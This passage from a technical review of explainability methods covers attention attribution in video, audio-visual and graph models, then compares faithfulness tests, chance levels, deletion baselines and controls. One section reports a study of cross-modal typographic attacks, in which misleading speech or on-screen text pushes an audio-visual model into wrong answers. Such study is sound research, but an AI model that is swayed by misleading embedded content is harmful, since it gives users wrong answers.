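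These experiments block whole types of attention, so they don't explain individual answers. *CircuitProbe* (2025) comes closer to doing so by blocking attention from the final token to all the tokens of one object and a margin of neighbouring tokens, then measuring how much the answer's probability falls. Treating the object as a group reduces the problem of repeated content, but the tester has to know beforehand which object to block.

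Looking only at which frames receive attention is less informative. *APPO* (2026) compared right and wrong answers to the same questions. In 20.1% of cases the model focused on the same frames for both, and in another 23.5% the frames were less than three seconds apart on average.

### Video with sound

*Where and When* (Chen, Hummel and colleagues, 2021) describes STAN, a model that recognises events such as someone playing the violin and has separate maps for space and time. STAN divides a video into one-second segments. One learned gate gives each position in the picture a value between 0 and 1, and another gives each second a single value based on both sound and picture. STAN multiplies the two and scales the features by the result before classifying them. Unlike transformer attention weights, the gate values need not sum to one, so a violin that plays throughout can get a value near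 1 in every second.

The study tested faithfulness by adding noise to the features without altering the gates. Noise in features with gate values of at least 0.5 changed STAN's predictions considerably, while noise in the others had almost no effect. The design makes this result likely, since a gate value near zero nearly removes a feature and any noise in it. That is also a good reason to trust gate values more than weights from a deep transformer.

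To measure plausibility, the researchers compared the value for each second with human labels of when the sound occurred, coded as 0 or 1. The average error was 0.46, 0.40 and 0.37 on three datasets. A constant value of 0.5 would have an error of 0.5, so the raw values are only slightly informative on the first dataset. Rounding the values to 0 or 1 reduced the errors to 0.29, 0.24 and 0.20.

Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, examined attention in a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a large model that receives both sound and video. They gave it clips in which speech or on-screen text named a wrong answer for part of the time. They then measured how much of the model's attention to the audio went to the misleading speech, or how much of its attention to the video went to the frames with misleading text.

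In balanced samples, the misleading speech received 44.7% of the audio attention when the model answered correctly and 57.3% when it answered wrongly. For on-screen text, the shares were 34.3% and 43.9%. The misleading content filled a quarter of some clips and half of others. Longer speech attracted more attention and caused more errors (83% against 66%), which widens the gap in attention between correct and wrong answers. The next table separates the two durations and uses all the examples.

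| Misleading content | Part of the clip | Attention share, right answers | Attention share, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 25% | 39.0% | 41.2% |
| Speech | 50% | 60.6% | 67.6% |
| On-screen text | 25% | 26.7% | 34.5% |
| On-screen text | 50% | 44.3% | 52.5% |

The difference persisted but was small for short speech. It appeared only when the misleading content and the question concerned the same modality. When misleading speech was paired with a question about the picture, or misleading text with a question about the sound, the difference was small or reversed.

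Chen and Ghadiyaram then added a warning to the prompt. In the 16 speech examples where this corrected the answer, the attention share fell by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and in 20 text examples it fell by 10.9 points. This fits the idea that attention to misleading content leads to errors. But with the original model and 100 other recordings, moving the misleading sentence from early to late in the clip raised its share from 42.8% to 50.6%, while accuracy stayed at 23%. Position therefore affects attention without necessarily affecting the answer. The researchers only read the attention weights and did not test whether suppressing attention to the misleading stretch would correct the answers.

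### Attention along the edges of a graph

A graph consists of nodes connected by edges, such as scientific papers connected by citations. In a graph attention network (GAT), each node is a token, and in each layer it attends only to itself and its direct neighbours. Information from a node two edges away therefore takes two layers to arrive, and it may arrive by several paths.

Researchers have usually explained such networks by averaging each edge's attention weight over the layers. This ignores where the edge lies in relation to the node whose prediction they want to explain. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, propose GATT, which follows every path to that target node. For each path that starts with a given edge, GATT multiplies the edge's weight by all the later weights on the path, then adds up the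 products. If A_l[j, i] is the weight with which node j draws on node i in layer l, and v is the target, then

attribution of edge i → j = Σ_l P_l[v, j] · A_l[j, i], where P_l = A_L · … · A_(l+1)

In the last layer P_l is the identity matrix, so only edges that lead directly to v count there.

For example, suppose node A is connected to B and C, which are both connected to D. The model has two layers, and in the second, A attends to itself with a weight of 0.2. The table shows the four edges that lead towards A.

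| Edge | Weight, layer 1 | Weight, layer 2 | Plain average | GATT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.58 |
| C → A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.32 |
| D → B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
| D → C | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |

Averaging ranks D → C first because C attends strongly to D, whereas GATT ranks it last because A attends only weakly to C. GATT excludes the second-layer weights of D → B and D → C because nothing that reaches B or C in the last layer can reach A. Adding the two paths from D gives 0.57, which is also D's entry in the product of the two attention matrices. GATT is therefore close to attention rollout, but it assigns relevance to edges and uses each node's learned weight on itself instead of a fixed one half. Like rollout, it does not account for the values that the nodes pass on.

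#### Faithfulness compared with plain averaging

GATT only reads attention, but Shin and colleagues tested it by altering attention. They set one edge's score to zero before the softmax, measured the fall in the probability of the predicted class, and correlated these falls with the attributions. They used 100 target nodes per dataset and two versions of the network, the original GAT and the later GATv2. These are results for two-layer networks on five of the seven datasets:

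| Dataset | GAT, GATT | GAT, plain average | GATv2, GATT | GATv2, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Pubmed | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Arxiv | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Cornell | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Wisconsin | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The improvement is large and consistent on GAT, and three-layer networks give similar results. On GATv2, GATT usually beats averaging, but the correlations are weak. Shin and colleagues conclude that attention-based graph networks are "highly explainable". Their correlations support this for GAT but not for GATv2. GATT does better on GATv2 at predicting which edges change the predicted class, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.73 to 1.00 in two-layer networks.

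The test itself may contribute to the weak correlations. As with AtMan, setting a negative score to zero raises the edge's weight instead of lowering it. The error stays small in GAT, which shrinks negative scores before the softmax, but it can be larger in GATv2, which can produce strongly negative scores.

Much of GATT's advantage comes from accounting for how close each edge is to the target. A simpler version adds the edge's weight once for every path and ignores the weights later on that path. On Cora with a two-layer GAT, its correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the full method. With three layers, the gap was wider (0.64 compared with 0.86) because more of the information fades along longer paths.

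Shin and colleagues also tested artificial graphs for which the correct explanation is known. In one, some nodes are infected, and the correct explanation is the path from an infected node to the target. On GAT, the area under the ROC curve was 0.998 for GATT, 0.947 for integrated gradients and 0.879 for averaging. On GATv2, it was 0.863, 0.785 and 0.472, respectively. These results support GATT on both versions, provided that the networks learned to follow the infection path.

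#### Graph transformers

A graph transformer lets every node attend to every other node, whether or not an edge connects them. A distant node can influence the target in one layer. To account for the graph's structure, the model needs other information, such as the distance between nodes. One could still compute GATT's sum over paths, but most of the attributions would belong to pairs of nodes without an edge, so a chemist could not read them as bonds in a molecule.

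Shin and colleagues leave out graph transformers because other researchers have already developed attention methods for transformers. Those methods include rollout and Chefer's method, which were tested mainly on text and images. These tests do not establish that the methods are faithful on graphs, where two nodes with the same features may play different roles because of their connections. AtMan's similarity step would be especially risky because it could suppress both nodes when only one affected the prediction.

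## Why quality scores from different data types are not comparable as they stand

The scores of AtMan, STAG and GATT can't be compared to find which kind of data is easiest to explain, because each measures something different. AtMan's 73.7 on questions about text is the share of relevance inside a marked answer. STAG's 54.4 on sound captions is the overlap with a time span, and GATT's 0.85 on a citation network is a correlation with the effect of cutting edges.

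The tests differ most in what they compare an explanation with.

| Compared with | What a good score can show | What it cannot show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | The map points where a person would point | That the model used that part | AtMan on photographs |
| The effect of deletion | The output depends on the removed parts | Whether the lost information or the strangeness of the altered input changed the output | GradientSHAP on synthetic voices |
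| Another method | The two methods agree | That either is right | Attention and permutation importance on tables |
| A known synthetic truth | The method recovers the rules behind the data | That it works as well on real data, or that the model learned those rules | SHAPformer on artificial load |
| An outside experiment | The explanation predicts something in the world | That it describes the model | Geneformer's attention and suppressed genes |

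Tests of the same kind can also disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite Tomsett and colleagues, who found that several popular measures of faithfulness correlated only weakly with each other, and that the method that came first on one measure often came last on another. They also cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. Low agreement with another method may therefore be normal.

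### Chance levels

Even on a single measure, the score of an uninformative map depends on the data. Deiseroth and colleagues computed AtMan's precision and recall from the relevance x_i of each token and a label y_i, which is 1 inside the marked area and 0 outside it:

precision = Σ x_i y_i / Σ x_i

recall = Σ (x_i / max x) y_i / Σ y_i

If a map gives every token the same relevance, its precision is the share of the input that the label covers. This share is about 56% on OpenImages and about 2.2% on SQuAD, where the average answer has 3.4 tokens and the average paragraph has 152.7. The next table shows how far each method gets from this chance level towards a perfect 100, using (score − chance) / (100 − chance).

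| Method | Precision, photographs | Distance covered | Precision, text | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtMan | 65.5 | 22% | 73.7 | 73% |
| Integrated gradients | 60.5 | 10% | 49.5 | 48% |
| Input multiplied by its gradient | 59.1 | 7% | 51.7 | 51% |
| Chefer's method | 58.3 | 5% | 72.7 | 72% |
| Grad-CAM | 55.2 | −2% | – | – |
| Attention rollout | 43.6 | −28% | 23.1 | 21% |

AtMan's scores on text and photographs are only 8 points apart, but on text it covers more than three times as much of the distance from chance to a perfect score. On photographs, Grad-CAM and rollout score below a map with no information. The chance level for text is approximate because it is one average divided by another. The 56% chance level for photographs may be too low a baseline, since people tend to put the object in the middle of the picture and a map that always favoured the centre would probably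 score higher.

Recall has the opposite problem, because a flat, uninformative map scores 100% by the formula, far above AtMan's 15.7% on photographs. A map with one spike inside the label has perfect precision, but its recall is one divided by the number of labelled tokens, which is about 29% for an answer of 3.4 tokens and about 1% for an object that covers 81 of 144 patches. AtMan's recall on text was 93.4%, and Deiseroth and colleagues acknowledge that short answers partly explain the high values there.

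The same flat map would score zero on the overlap measure that Cascone and colleagues used for captions and 0.5 on the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which Kendiukhov used for genes.

### Ceilings and test settings

The best achievable score may also be well below the top of the scale. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues, 2026) adapts image classifiers to output an attribution for each of 49 patches along with the class. It compares these attributions with SHAP values estimated from 500 altered copies of each image. The overlap between the ten highest-ranked patches from each method was 0.279, where 1 means the same ten patches and a random choice would give about 0.12.

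An overlap of 0.279 with SHAP is good because SHAP's own results vary so much between runs. When Yoshikawa and colleagues ran SHAP twice on the same model with different random samples, the two runs had an overlap of only 0.211. They suggest that their model may average out the noise in SHAP's estimates. The same score of 0.279 would be weak against a precise reference.

Small choices in how a test is set up can change a score as much as the choice of method. Kendiukhov varied the number of cells, the number of genes and the threshold for calling a gene affected. Across the 27 combinations, the AUROC of plain correlation ranged from 0.62 to 0.76. That difference of 0.14 is larger than the 0.09 gap between attention and correlation in retinal cells.

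The choice of measure can even reverse a trend. Kendiukhov derived gene networks from scGPT's attention using 200, 1,000 and 3,000 kidney cells. AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.93 as the number of cells grew, but F1 for the highest-ranked links fell between 200 and 1,000 cells in all nine runs. Both results can hold because AUROC reflects the whole ranking and F1 only its top.

Scores can also be based on different cases. When Cascone and colleagues applied STAG to eight audio models, each model wrote its own captions and was scored only on the sounds those captions mentioned. Of the 1,000 sounds in AudioTime, Kimi-Audio was scored on 265 and Gemma 4 on 47. A model that names only obvious sounds may therefore have an advantage.

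### What deletion means in different data

Deletion test scores are not directly comparable across data types, even though the test needs no annotation, because each type needs its own way to represent something missing.

| Data | Common replacement | How the model may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A mask marker, or nothing | Familiar to models trained on masked text, but often ungrammatical for others |
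| Images | A grey, black or blurred patch | A real dark or smooth surface |
| Audio, in time | Silence | A normal pause, or an impossible gap inside a word |
| Audio, in frequency | A band cut from the recording | A sound with a gap that few recordings have |
| Time series | The variable's average | A real, unremarkable reading |
| Tables | A value from another row | A real value, possibly in an impossible combination |
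| Gene data | The gene left out of the list | A gene that is inactive in this cell |

Some replacements for hidden parts of an input produce an input unlike anything in the training data. Others look normal but add information. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026), a method for time series, replaces hidden segments with each variable's mean. A patient's average blood pressure is a plausible reading, so the model may treat it as evidence of good health instead of missing data. Deleting a gene from Geneformer's ranked list also moves every later gene up one rank.

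According to Sarpong and Commey, Sturmfels and colleagues found that changing the baseline for integrated gradients from zero to the mean can change the sign of the attribution for most of an input's features.

Deletion results are also hard to compare between models. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) sets the vectors of the 5% to 30% highest-ranked tokens to zero and measures how much performance drops. Performance drops more for the paper's own model than for an ordinary transformer, which the paper treats as a sign of more faithful explanations, but the model may just cope less well with zeros. The paper also tests random rankings, which help to separate the two possibilities if each model's drop is compared with its own drop under random deletion.

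One remedy is the ROAR test (remove and retrain), which Sarpong and Commey describe. The tester deletes the highest-ranked features from the whole dataset, trains a new model on what remains, and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after random deletion. Because the new model is trained on inputs with gaps, the gaps no longer fall outside its training data. However, every point on the curve requires a full training run. The result also applies to the new model, which may use a feature that the original ignored.

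### Training the model on the changes

A more direct solution is to train the original model on the changes that will later test it. In 2026 Madsen and colleagues made this a condition of faithfulness. They define the attribution of token i as the fall in the output score ℓ when a stand-in for "absent" replaces the token:

α_i = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without i)

An explanation is faithful for a stated set of changes if it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the change in the model's output predicted from the attributions to be within a chosen tolerance of the change that occurs. The second, validity, requires training to have included the altered states or explicitly prepared the model for them. For changes inside the network, this means the edited values must stay within the range seen in training.

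The language model Steerling-8B meets the validity condition for missing words by design. During training, each token has a probability of being replaced by a mask marker, and the model learns to restore the original. This probability varies between 0 and 1, so the model sees texts with any share of their words missing.

In any modality, the model should have been trained on the kinds of input changes used to explain it. SHAPformer meets this condition because its training hides inputs at random. For existing forecasting models, Hertel and colleagues shorten the history or mark values as missing, which comes closer to meeting the condition than inventing readings does. AtMan, STAG and LEAF-X make changes that the models they explain were not trained on.

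Two problems remain even when the condition is met. First, training can include a type of change without covering every instance of it. SHAPformer's 13 inputs have 8,192 combinations, so training can cover all of them. A text of 100 tokens has about 10³⁰ combinations, so the model has to generalise to almost all of them.

Attributions can also mispredict the effect of a valid change. Suppose a review contains "dull" and "tedious", and the score for "negative" falls by 3 only if both are missing. Deleting either word alone has no effect, so each has an attribution of zero, and the attributions predict no change when both disappear. The explanation is wrong for that pair even if the model handles the mask marker well. Measured faithfulness therefore depends on which changes the tester includes, and a score for single deletions is not comparable with one for deletions of half the input.

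### Changing attention instead of the input

AtMan leaves the input unchanged, but lowering one token's attention weight raises the others. This effect can be large when the token is an attention sink. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of zero, and two other tokens have weights of 0.06 and 0.04. If the tester masks the sink completely, the other weights rise to 0.6 and 0.4, and the head's output becomes ten times as large. The prediction might change sharply even though the sink contributed no information.

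Partial suppression has the opposite weakness. Suppose AtMan's additive variant reduces a token to a tenth of its strength before normalisation. A token that held half of a head's attention drops to about 9%, but one that held 95% drops only to about 66%. If the output stays the same, the tester cannot tell whether the token was unimportant or the suppression was too weak.

In tests on photographs, Deiseroth and colleagues found that complete masking always overlapped less with human outlines than partial suppression did. This does not show which method is more faithful. The masked version also seems to have hidden single patches, while the best version suppressed similar patches together.

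Neither approach guarantees that the model reaches the altered output in the same way as the original one. In an image model, the predicted class might stay the same after masking even though the model now recognises it from other features. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) checks for this by comparing the model's internal computation on the masked and clean images. It also uses a black input to test whether evidence for the class can arise without any image content. Comparing internal computations would also be possible for masked attention in any transformer, since it needs only the internal vectors from both runs.

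### Controls that work for any data

Some controls do not depend on the type of data, and the simplest is a random ranking. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) deletes parts of a sales history in order of attribution and in random order, then compares how fast the forecast gets worse. Across five random seeds, the gap between the two orders stayed between 0.216 and 0.263, and between 0.269 and 0.284 when the test restored parts instead of deleting them. The ranking therefore contains information about the model. Each test used only 30 series, but they were drawn at random from a panel of 174,685, not selected as easy cases.

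Beating a random map is easy if all inputs have similar explanations. Yoshikawa and colleagues tested this by training a model with explanation maps shuffled between images. The model still achieved 96% of the improvement in rank correlation, but only 57% of the improvement in picking the single most important patch. Most of the gain in rank correlation therefore came from a general pattern that did not depend on matching each image with its own explanation. An average map over all inputs would be a useful control for this pattern. In gene data, the variance of each gene served as such a control and beat attention.

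Another control is an untrained network. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) explains predictions of how cells respond when a gene changes. It uses synthetic data with known gene regulation and a model that combines scGPT with a second network, STATE. For comparison, it also explains five copies of the model with entirely random weights and five in which scGPT is trained but STATE is not. Any regulatory links that the fully random copies seem to show come from the network's design. Sarpong and Commey describe such checks as necessary but not sufficient, since an explanation can change with the model's weights and still be wrong.

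A test that alters attention heads uses altered random heads as the comparison. The tester must also confirm that the intervention changed the model, because an unchanged result may mean only that the intervention failed. Kendiukhov measured the change in Geneformer's internal vectors and found maximum cosine distances between 0.023 and 0.190, depending on the intervention. These distances show that the interventions changed the model, but the tester has to check for change at the layer from which the test takes its attention scores.

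A positive control guards against the opposite error, where the test misses a correct explanation. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the gene study lacks a decisive positive control. Sarpong and Commey describe how Bastings and colleagues solved this problem for text by planting an artificial shortcut in the training data, such as a word that gives away the label, and confirming that the model relied on it. A good explanation should then rank that word near the top. The same method would work with a beep in a recording, a spike in a time series or an extra column in a table. Ordinary synthetic data establishes only what generated the data, while this method also establishes what the model uses.

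### A common protocol

These controls could form one protocol for every data type:

1. State which output the explanation concerns, what counts as one feature and what stands for a missing feature. These are among the ten items on Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist.
2. Use changes from the model's training where possible. Otherwise, measure how far they move its internal vectors.
3. Delete equal amounts in the order of the explanation, in random order and in the order of an average map. For sound, equal amounts should mean equal energy as well as equal duration.
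4. Plant a shortcut that the model demonstrably uses, and repeat the test on a model with random weights.
5. Report the chance level and, where the reference is noisy, how well it agrees with itself.

The last step lets readers place a score between a floor and a ceiling, as in the table for AtMan. This would remove differences that come only from the measure, though it would not make a photograph as easy to explain as a paragraph.

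SHAPformer comes closest on the second step. Hertel and colleagues also tested it on artificial data, but they did not run a deletion test against a random order on real data. Yoshikawa and colleagues have the most complete set of comparisons for images, and they kept agreement with the reference separate from deletion. Their explanations beat random ones in all 40 deletion comparisons and matched or beat SHAP in 36, but the training did not include masked patches.

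Kendiukhov used the widest range of controls, though mainly to test a claim about cells. Cascone and colleagues used the other sounds in a caption as a control, but did not use random deletions of equal size. None of these four studies follows the whole protocol, and each covers only one kind of data.
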